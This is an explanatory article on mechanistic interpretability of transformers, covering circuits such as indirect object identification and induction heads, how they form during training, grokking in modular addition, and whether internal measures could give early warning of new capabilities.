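# Mechanistic explanation of transformers and its value to safety and society

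## What it means to explain a transformer mechanistically

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on transformers. Engineers write the code that trains a transformer, but they do not write the procedures it uses to complete a sentence or answer a question. Training produces those procedures in the form of millions or billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability (some writers prefer "mechanistic explainability") is the study of the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

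Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish this work from methods that only show which parts of an input matter most to an output. People have since used the term much more broadly. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses, the loosest of which covers all research on interpreting AI. The strictest requires a causal account of the steps inside the network that turn input into output. Hopes for safety mostly depend on the strict sense, because anyone who wants to rely on a mechanism or alter it needs to know that it actually causes the behavior they care about.

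### From text to prediction

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: the surname "Dursley" might become "D", "urs" and "ley". It then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In a small model the list has hundreds of entries, in a large one tens of thousands. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part and a second part called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both parts read the current vector and add something to it. If $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, then, apart from some rescaling steps,

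$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention part adds and $f_i^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Since components write to it only by addition, the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything that every component wrote along the way. A researcher can therefore ask how much a single component contributed. A component in layer 10 can also pick up something that layer 2 wrote, and this is how parts of the network that sit far apart come to work together.

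After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In training, the model makes such a prediction at each position of a huge body of real text, and the loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Nothing in the procedure mentions grammar, names or facts. Whatever machinery the network has for handling them took shape because it made the next token easier to predict. (Developers of chat assistants add further rounds of training afterwards.)

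The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads working side by side. Heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, whereas an MLP works on each position separately. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, a head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

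Here the four $W$ matrices hold learned weights and $d$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The right-hand formula is the query-key part, which determines where the head attends. It compares a query from the current position, $W_Q x_i$, with a key from every position up to and including the current one, $W_K x_j$, and a good match gives a large weight $A_{ij}$. The softmax makes the weights sum to one. The product $W_O W_V$ is the output-value part, which determines what the head copies from those positions into the current one. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two parts are separable. For example, one head might attend to the most recent name and raise the probability of that name, while another head with the same query-key part but a different output-value part might lower it.

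### Features, and why single neurons mislead

Someone can know a transformer's architecture without knowing what its numbers represent. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, which are the vectors it computes as it runs. For example, at the token "dog", the active features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*).

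Individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, are a bad place to look for features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and no single label fits it. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons.

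*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates sharing with a network that must store three colours in two dimensions. Suppose each colour is represented by an arrow of length one, with the arrows spaced 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, reading the vector along the three arrows gives 1 for red and −½ for each of the others. Setting negative values to zero, as a common type of neuron does, recovers red exactly. If red and green are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both colours show up at half strength. The scheme works well as long as the colours seldom coincide. Neither of the two axes belongs to a single colour, so a researcher who inspected one axis at a time would see a mixture of colours.

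In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

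That is a demonstration in toy networks. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, are careful to point out; they cite work in which neurons took on several meanings even though there were enough neurons to go round. Whatever the cause, researchers have largely given up on reading neurons one by one and look for directions instead. They have a few standard tools for this:

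- A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, for example whether the current word is a noun or a verb.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break activations into many features, few of which are active at once, so that the vector at "dog" might come apart into "animal", "pet" and a handful of others.
- A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from activations to change behaviour, such as a direction that makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request.

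Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering support different conclusions. A successful probe shows that information can be read from the model's activations, but later layers may ignore it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so somebody has to work out what each feature means and whether the model uses it. Steering changes behaviour, so it is causal evidence, but Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls refusal may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

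### Testing a claim about a circuit

A circuit is a connected part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation using the features the model represents. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model's task was to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". It gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

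The circuit has 26 heads. Its main path starts with heads that, at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has already appeared. Two of these are induction heads, whose formation researchers have studied more closely than that of any other circuit. A second group carries the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other heads attend to the same places as the name movers but make the answer less likely, a real example of similar query-key behaviour with the opposite output. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads hedge against confident mistakes.

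One way to check an explanation like this is ablation, which means removing or disabling a component and seeing what the model can no longer do. The crudest version replaces the component's output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output, so the resulting damage can be misleading. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name was present but removed which name it was.

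Activation patching is more precise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved version. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Because both prompts are English statements about places, patching does not detect the components that handle English or geography in general. Its results concern only the difference between the two prompts, which is both the method's strength and its main pitfall.

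Patching can run in two directions. Putting a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how far the two results can differ, using a made-up circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third that produces the output.

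| How the output depends on A and B | Corrupt A alone in a normal run | Restore A alone in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour stays broken |
| Either one will do | Behaviour survives | Behaviour returns |

In the bottom row, A is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who removed components only one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B does anything.

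In real models, other components can take over when one is removed. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, and to their surprise the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, had taken over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters. By Heimersheim and Nanda's account, that model made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 points to the logit of the right answer lowers the logit by only 0.6, because a backup supplies the other 1.4. So a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Researchers can address this by disabling the backups too, or by measuring what the component contributes directly to the output while the model is intact.

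Researchers can also test whether a circuit as a whole is sufficient. When Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside their circuit and left the MLPs alone, the model kept 87% of its margin between the two names. That is a good score for a hand-built explanation, but the explanation is incomplete. A deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

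### Three questions about one behaviour

People often conflate what a model does, which mechanism does it, and how that mechanism came to exist. Behavioural evaluation addresses the first by testing only the model's outputs. In such tests on the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small is almost always right.

The circuit gives a reason for the model's behavior, which suggests where the model should fail. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, as a control, the share was 0.4%. This is a fair example of what mechanistic explanation offers and of how modest the gain can be, since Wang and colleagues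 acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

Neither kind of evidence explains why the circuit is there. That requires a developmental explanation, an account of how training produced the mechanism, and the backup heads show why a finished model is a poor basis for one. Wang and colleagues reasonably suggested that these heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout cannot be the only cause. To explain how a mechanism developed, researchers have to follow a network through its checkpoints, the copies saved during training, or change the training and see whether the mechanism still forms.

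Tracing a circuit takes much more computing power and researchers' time than running behavioural tests, which are quick and need no access to a model's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for this work: researchers understand a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Many researchers assume that such understanding makes AI safer, but Barez and colleagues, whose survey runs to the middle of 2026, call that assumption largely untested. What does anyone gain from knowing which mechanism produces a behaviour and how training built it? Does this knowledge benefit the company that trains the model, the auditor who has to judge it, scientists who want to learn from it, or the people affected by it?

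## How a circuit forms: the case of induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Dursley" has already followed "Mrs" in a story, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in the training data, so it is a small algorithm rather than a table of common phrases. Researchers have closely tracked how induction heads form, which makes them a good case for judging how much we can explain about a circuit by studying its development.

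### The circuit, token by token

Barez and colleagues illustrate the circuit with the sequence A B C A B ?, where C would continue the repeated pattern. Suppose that A, B and C are the model's whole vocabulary. To predict C, the circuit needs two heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies the token there into the current position's residual stream. Each position then holds its own token and a record of the one before it. At the last position, the induction head, which is in a later layer, forms its query from the current token, B, and its keys from the records the previous-token head wrote. The query therefore best matches the position whose record is B, where the token is C.

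The numbers in this table are made up. A match scores 4, anything else scores 0, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights.

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Match with the query B | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | C | B | 4 | 0.93 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | B | A | 0 | 0.02 |

The induction head then copies what it attends to. If a full unit of attention adds 4 to a token's logit, C gains about 3.7 while A and B gain about 0.14 each. If nothing else distinguishes the three tokens, C has a probability of about 95%, compared with 33% for a random guess.

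Without the previous-token head, there are no records to match, so all five positions get a weight of 0.2. A and B each occur twice and C only once, so copying favours A and B, and the probability of C drops to 18%. In this example, having only the induction head is worse than having neither head. The previous-token head alone doesn't help either, because no later component uses its records.

A standard transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head, because an attention score depends only on what the two positions contain. Until a head in an earlier layer has written information about B at the position of C, nothing there marks it as the place to attend to.

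### The founding study

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training at the AI company Anthropic. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The researchers identified induction heads by their behaviour when a model processed the same string of random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, an induction head attended to the token that had come next the first time and made that token more likely. Because the tokens were random, memorised phrases could not help the model predict them.

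Induction heads are defined by their behaviour, which more than one mechanism can produce. In GPT-2, the same researchers saw signs of a different mechanism. An earlier head attends from the second B to the first B and copies the first B's position rather than its token. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

They wanted to know whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using the text in its prompt, without changing its weights. To measure it they took the loss at the 500th token of a text and subtracted the loss at the 50th:

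$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. Early in training, the gap was less than 0.15. It widened to about 0.4 in a narrow window, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

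Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a bump there, the only place where it didn't flatten steadily. The single-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and hardly any in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues called the episode a phase change. A phase change, also commonly called a phase transition, is a sharp change in a model's behaviour or internals over a short stretch of training.

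The changes in the model's predictions also fit with induction heads forming. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two cases of "Mrs Dursley", and this is the mistake an induction head should cause. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that one paragraph is anecdotal evidence, but errors of the predicted kind are stronger evidence than improvements, which almost any change could bring.

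From this the researchers hypothesized that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Since literal copying could hardly explain that much, they suggested that the same heads also complete looser patterns, where the earlier token only resembles the current one. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head passed the copying test and also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on the right earlier examples in a made-up classification task.

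Oddly, the in-context learning score after the phase change was about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in the largest one. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the score doesn't reflect it. The score therefore doesn't measure everything people mean when they praise a large model for learning from its prompt.

### Which of the evidence is causal

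Things that happen together during training need not cause each other. So the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In an ordinary head, the key at position $j$ comes from position $j$ alone. In the "smeared key" version it blends in the key from one position earlier:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

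Here $k_j^h$ is the key of head $h$ at position $j$, $\alpha^h$ is a single number learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the key at C now contains some of the key of B, so one head can find C without a previous-token head. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner, and both happened. However, the published smeared-key models have only one or two layers, and the change may help a model in ways other than making induction heads easier to form.

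The other causal evidence comes from ablation. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads removed nearly all in-context learning. The researchers did not run ablations on the full-scale models, because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the model does. They rated the strength of their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
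|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grade drops for small models with MLPs because, as Olsson and colleagues explain, attention heads and MLPs could also produce in-context learning together, which makes the effect of removing one head harder to interpret. In large models, the main rival explanation is that other circuits spanning several layers form in the same window, and these models have many more heads from which such circuits could form. Each large model also had only about 15 checkpoints, at doubling intervals, so the shape of the change is much less certain than in the small models.

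Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head in a finished model also cannot show that the ability appeared because the head formed. Of the two experiments, only the smeared-key one gives direct evidence on this.

Later studies of larger pretrained models reached different conclusions about the role of induction heads in few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task that the prompt demonstrates with a few examples. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that disabling 1% of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance substantially, and much more than disabling random heads did. But *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which used 19 natural-language tasks, attributes few-shot learning mainly to function-vector heads, which write a compact representation of the demonstrated task.

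The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did in all three models tested, while removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss score. The 2022 hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well for token loss, which Olsson and colleagues measured, but less well for the few-shot learning that made in-context learning famous.

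### Taking the circuit apart during training

Ablations and checkpoints do not explain why the circuit appears so abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this question with a model small enough to train on a 2018 laptop in about seven minutes. It had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the model had to use the context instead of memorising them.

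At first the model learned to choose between the two labels on show, which made it right half the time. It stayed on that plateau for a good while. Then the loss fell suddenly, accuracy reached 99.99%, and the induction heads appeared. The researchers divided the finished circuit's work into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position.
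3. A second-layer head takes its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. The second-layer head matches its query to a key.
5. It copies what it finds there to the output.

To see how the parts of the circuit depend on each other, the researchers used a method they call clamping. They fixed chosen activations at ideal values from the start of training, so that one part worked perfectly, and watched how the model learned the rest.

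| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Computations 1 and 2 | Matching and copying | A much sharper fall, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Computations 1 and 2, and matching | Short plateau, then a fall of about 50,000 iterations |
| Computations 1 and 2, and matching | Copying | Smooth decline, no plateau |
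| Computations 1 and 2, and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

Some sudden change remained whenever two or more parts were left to learn, but it almost disappeared when only one was left. Singh and colleagues concluded that the circuit has three parts that develop gradually. The previous-token part covers computations 1 and 2. The matching part covers computation 4 and the query and key side of computation 3. The copying part covers computation 5 and the value side of computation 3. Earlier researchers had mostly taken copying for granted, but it affected when the circuit formed. With more possible labels, copying took longer to learn and the whole circuit formed later. More kinds of character also delayed the circuit, but by slowing the matching part.

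Clamping also showed that copying develops smoothly when the other parts of the circuit are already in place. In the checkpoints of an ordinary run, copying had seemed to appear in a sudden jump of its own. The researchers saw that jump in a progress measure, a number computed from a model's internals that tracks a circuit as it forms. A progress measure can therefore track a part accurately and still mislead researchers about what is delaying it.

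Many of the model's second-layer heads became induction heads in parallel, and their effects added up. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy by itself, but the model did about as well without it because the weaker heads together compensated for its absence. The induction heads took input from three previous-token heads in the first layer, with no one-to-one pairing. Any of the second-layer heads could learn the task when it was the only one available during training, but it took longer. The extra heads evidently speed up learning, although the finished model hardly needs them. This is a plausible source of some of the redundancy that complicates ablation studies, and it arose here without dropout.

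### How gradual parts make a sudden change

The explanation rests on multiplication. If a circuit works only as well as the product of its parts, then improving one part achieves little while the others are poor. Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of this from three vectors. The idea survives if each part is a single number, $a$, $b$ or $c$, with an ideal value of 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

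The second formula gives the speed at which training improves $a$, and the important factor in it is $bc$. If all three parts start at 0.1, $a$ improves at a speed of about 0.01. When all three reach 0.5, the speed is about 0.22, more than twenty times as high.

Under these equations, each part takes 5 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.2. In that time the loss only drops from 0.499 to 0.492, which looks flat on a graph. About 3 units later the parts reach 0.5 and the loss is 0.38. After another 1.4 units the parts reach 0.9 and the loss is below 0.04. The parts grow throughout, but most of the drop in loss comes in the last seventh of the time. If $b$ and $c$ are held at 1, $a$ grows at a rate of $1-a$. It then goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units, fastest at the start, with no plateau.

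Work on training data agrees with this account. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads in a language model. Those samples were spread evenly across training, even though the heads' induction scores jumped. When the researchers put influential samples from before or after the jump into the window where it happened, those worked as well, so the jump was not triggered by anything special in the data.

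### The order in which the parts form

Singh and colleagues found the three parts by experiment. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) set out to derive them in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their model has two layers, with one head in each and no MLPs, and it must read a list of $N$ items with their labels and then give the label of one item. They proved that training moves the model's weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In their experiments only three of these directions mattered, and they match the parts that Singh and colleagues had isolated: attending to the preceding item, matching the query to it, and passing the retrieved label to the output. Training worked just as well, and was slightly faster, with the other 16 directions switched off.

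They also proved that the parts emerge in a fixed order, the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. The output part forms first. Before any attention has formed, the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up a small share of that average, so passing it on already helps, though the benefit shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The matching part forms next. Even an untrained first layer carries a faint trace of each label's item, which gives the second layer something to match, but the signal is now of order $1/N^2$. Once these two parts work, training strongly pushes the first layer to attend to the right place, and the previous-token part forms quickly.

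The time until the whole circuit exists therefore grows with $N^2$, so doubling a long list makes the wait about four times as long. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that context length also helps predict when induction heads form in language-model training, in combination with batch size.

The proof assumes that all weights start at exactly zero, that each training step averages over all possible data, and that the vectors for different items are perpendicular. The timing result also assumes that only the three useful directions can change and that the question always concerns the last item on the list. Small experiments matched the predictions, but the theory describes a deliberately simplified transformer.

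### Rival circuits

A real model has other ways to predict the next token, and they affect whether an induction head forms at all. After "Alan", for instance, a model might simply have memorised that "Turing" usually follows. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the theory to this situation, again with two layers of one head each. The memorising circuit is a single part, so it forms first. From then on the loss is close to zero wherever memory gives the right answer, and those examples exert almost no pressure to build anything else. The pressure on the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction of what it would otherwise be:

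$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

Here $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of common tokens whose next token differs from the usual one. With made-up values of 20% and 10%, the fraction of the pressure that reaches the induction circuit is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. Repetition increases the pressure, which roughly triples if the relevant pair occurs three times in a long context instead of once. Natural language has many rare words and many words that cluster within a document, which helps explain why models trained on it develop induction heads so reliably.

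Induction circuits can also compete with each other. In a model with three layers of one head each, an induction circuit can form in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues found that the random starting weights decide which version forms. The version in layers 1 and 2 formed only when a component of the version in layers 2 and 3 had a large starting weight. Their explanation is that this weight strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and so leaves room for the one in layers 1 and 2. Since the outcome is already this complicated with three heads, trying to predict which heads will carry a circuit in a model with thousands looks unlikely to succeed, though it is much easier to predict that some induction circuit will form.

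The number of different patterns in the data also matters. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with MLPs on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state random processes. With few processes, the model memorised them all and failed on new ones. With more, it abruptly formed an induction circuit that worked on any process. In a middle range, it learned the general solution first, then drifted into memorising with further training. Gibson and colleagues attribute the boundary between memorising and generalising to a race between the memorising circuit and the induction circuit.

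A circuit can fade after it forms, even while some of its parts remain. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, returned to the character-labelling task but kept each character's label fixed, so that the model could benefit from memorising them. Induction-based learning appeared, then gave way to a mixed strategy in which the model used its memory of the labels to pick out the right one in the prompt. The second-layer induction heads barely changed, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current token instead. In a 12-layer version, the fading was so slow that training ended before it was complete.

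That result is a problem for identifying a mechanism by its parts, because the second-layer heads stayed nearly the same while the strategy they were part of changed. The two strategies also helped each other. The model struggled to learn in-context labelling when only that could solve the task, but learned it quickly when given second-layer weights from a model that had ended up with the mixed strategy.

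### From small models to large ones

Checkpoints from models of about a billion active parameters show both stability and turnover. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three openly available models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any one token. All three had several induction heads after roughly 6 to 23 billion tokens, or at most about 2% of their training. The earliest OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may well have formed sooner. So few checkpoints allow only a loose comparison with the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

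The heads in the induction circuit changed during training. Of all the heads that were in the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both points. Early on, the two strongest heads in OLMoE attended to the correct token 165 and 156 times as much as they would have if they had spread their attention evenly. By the end, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. In OLMo, by contrast, new heads joined and none left. Some heads that lost the induction pattern still contributed because they now detected repeated tokens, which is one step of induction. A map of the circuit drawn at an early checkpoint would therefore still be right about what the model can do at the end of training, but largely wrong about which heads do it.

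Small models may also mislead because a circuit from a model trained for one task shows only one way to solve it, and a large model may well solve it differently. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers only on a symbolic version of the task with Mary and John. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly, whereas GPT-2 small uses 26 heads spread over many layers. Adhikari suspects that a model that must learn all of language at once develops more complicated circuits than any single task requires.

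For a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the account of induction heads is about as complete as a mechanistic explanation gets. Researchers can read the circuit from the weights, remove it, speed up its formation by supplying its parts, and explain why the parts emerge in the order they do. In models with a billion parameters, they can observe induction heads forming and disappearing. In the founding study's largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning was correlational, and the later ablations support only part of that link. Frontier models are far larger and go through long additional stages of training that none of these studies cover. The behaviour these studies explain is also simple enough to describe in one sentence.

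## Whether circuit formation can warn of a new capability

The parts of an induction circuit grow for some time while the model is still bad at completing repeated patterns. If other abilities develop in the same way, a company that monitors a model's internals during training could learn that a capability is coming before output tests detect it. This warning would matter most for dangerous capabilities. When an ability can appear within a short stretch of training, failing to find it in one checkpoint is weak evidence that the next checkpoint lacks it. Barez and colleagues conclude that testing the outputs of intermediate checkpoints gives limited assurance about the finished model.

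A useful warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it. The time between the warning and the capability is the lead time. The warning also has to be absent from runs where the capability never appears, because a warning that occurs in every run is useless, however long its lead time. Researchers have to choose the measure and its threshold beforehand, because a transformer has thousands of internal quantities they could plot, and in hindsight a few will always have risen shortly before the capability appeared.

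### Modular addition and grokking

The best-understood case of a circuit forming before the behaviour is grokking. A network that groks memorises its training examples early, fails on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly starts to get them right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

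The finished network turns each number $n$ into an angle, $kn/113$ of a full turn, where $k$ is a whole number called a frequency. It then adds the two angles and outputs the number whose angle matches the total. For example, suppose $k = 14$ and the sum is 100 + 50. The number 100 becomes 1,400/113 turns, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another, so its angle is 140.2°. The number 50 becomes 6 full turns and 22/113 of another, so its angle is 70.1°. Together they make 66/113 of a turn, or 210.3°, which is the angle for 37.

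The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and it combines them with a school identity:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Here the right-hand side is −0.26 − 0.60 = −0.86, the cosine of 210.3°. A second identity, for the sine, completes the sum. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

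which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would leave too little margin: with $k = 14$ alone, 37 scores 1 and 45 scores 0.998. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if all five count equally, 37 scores 5 while 45 scores only about 1.4. Removing any of the five from the network's output hurt its performance badly. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

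Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. They used these measures on checkpoints to divide training into phases.

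| Phase | Epochs | What the ordinary loss shows | What the progress measures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The five frequencies play no part yet |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling, excluded loss levels off |

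Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, drives this process. The trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorised answers. The sudden success on new examples comes during this removal, after the circuit has formed.

For 8,000 epochs, a circuit was forming steadily inside the network, but the outputs did not show it. Nobody could have used these measures as a warning during that run, though, because the researchers read the five frequencies from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. The same measures might not fit another network either, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different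 circuits for the same task.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. The paper predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if it was trained further on too little data, and that an intermediate amount of data could produce partial generalisation. Its experiments confirmed both predictions. They concern the conditions under which a network generalises, but a warning would have to predict when a new capability will appear.

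### A measure that needs no known circuit

A progress measure for modular addition is useless to someone who doesn't know what the network is learning. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, avoids this problem. It describes how freely the weights can change without making the loss worse, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines it through volume. Start from weights at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

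$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\bigr)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $c$ and $m$ are further constants. In simple cases $m$ is 1 and the logarithm drops out.

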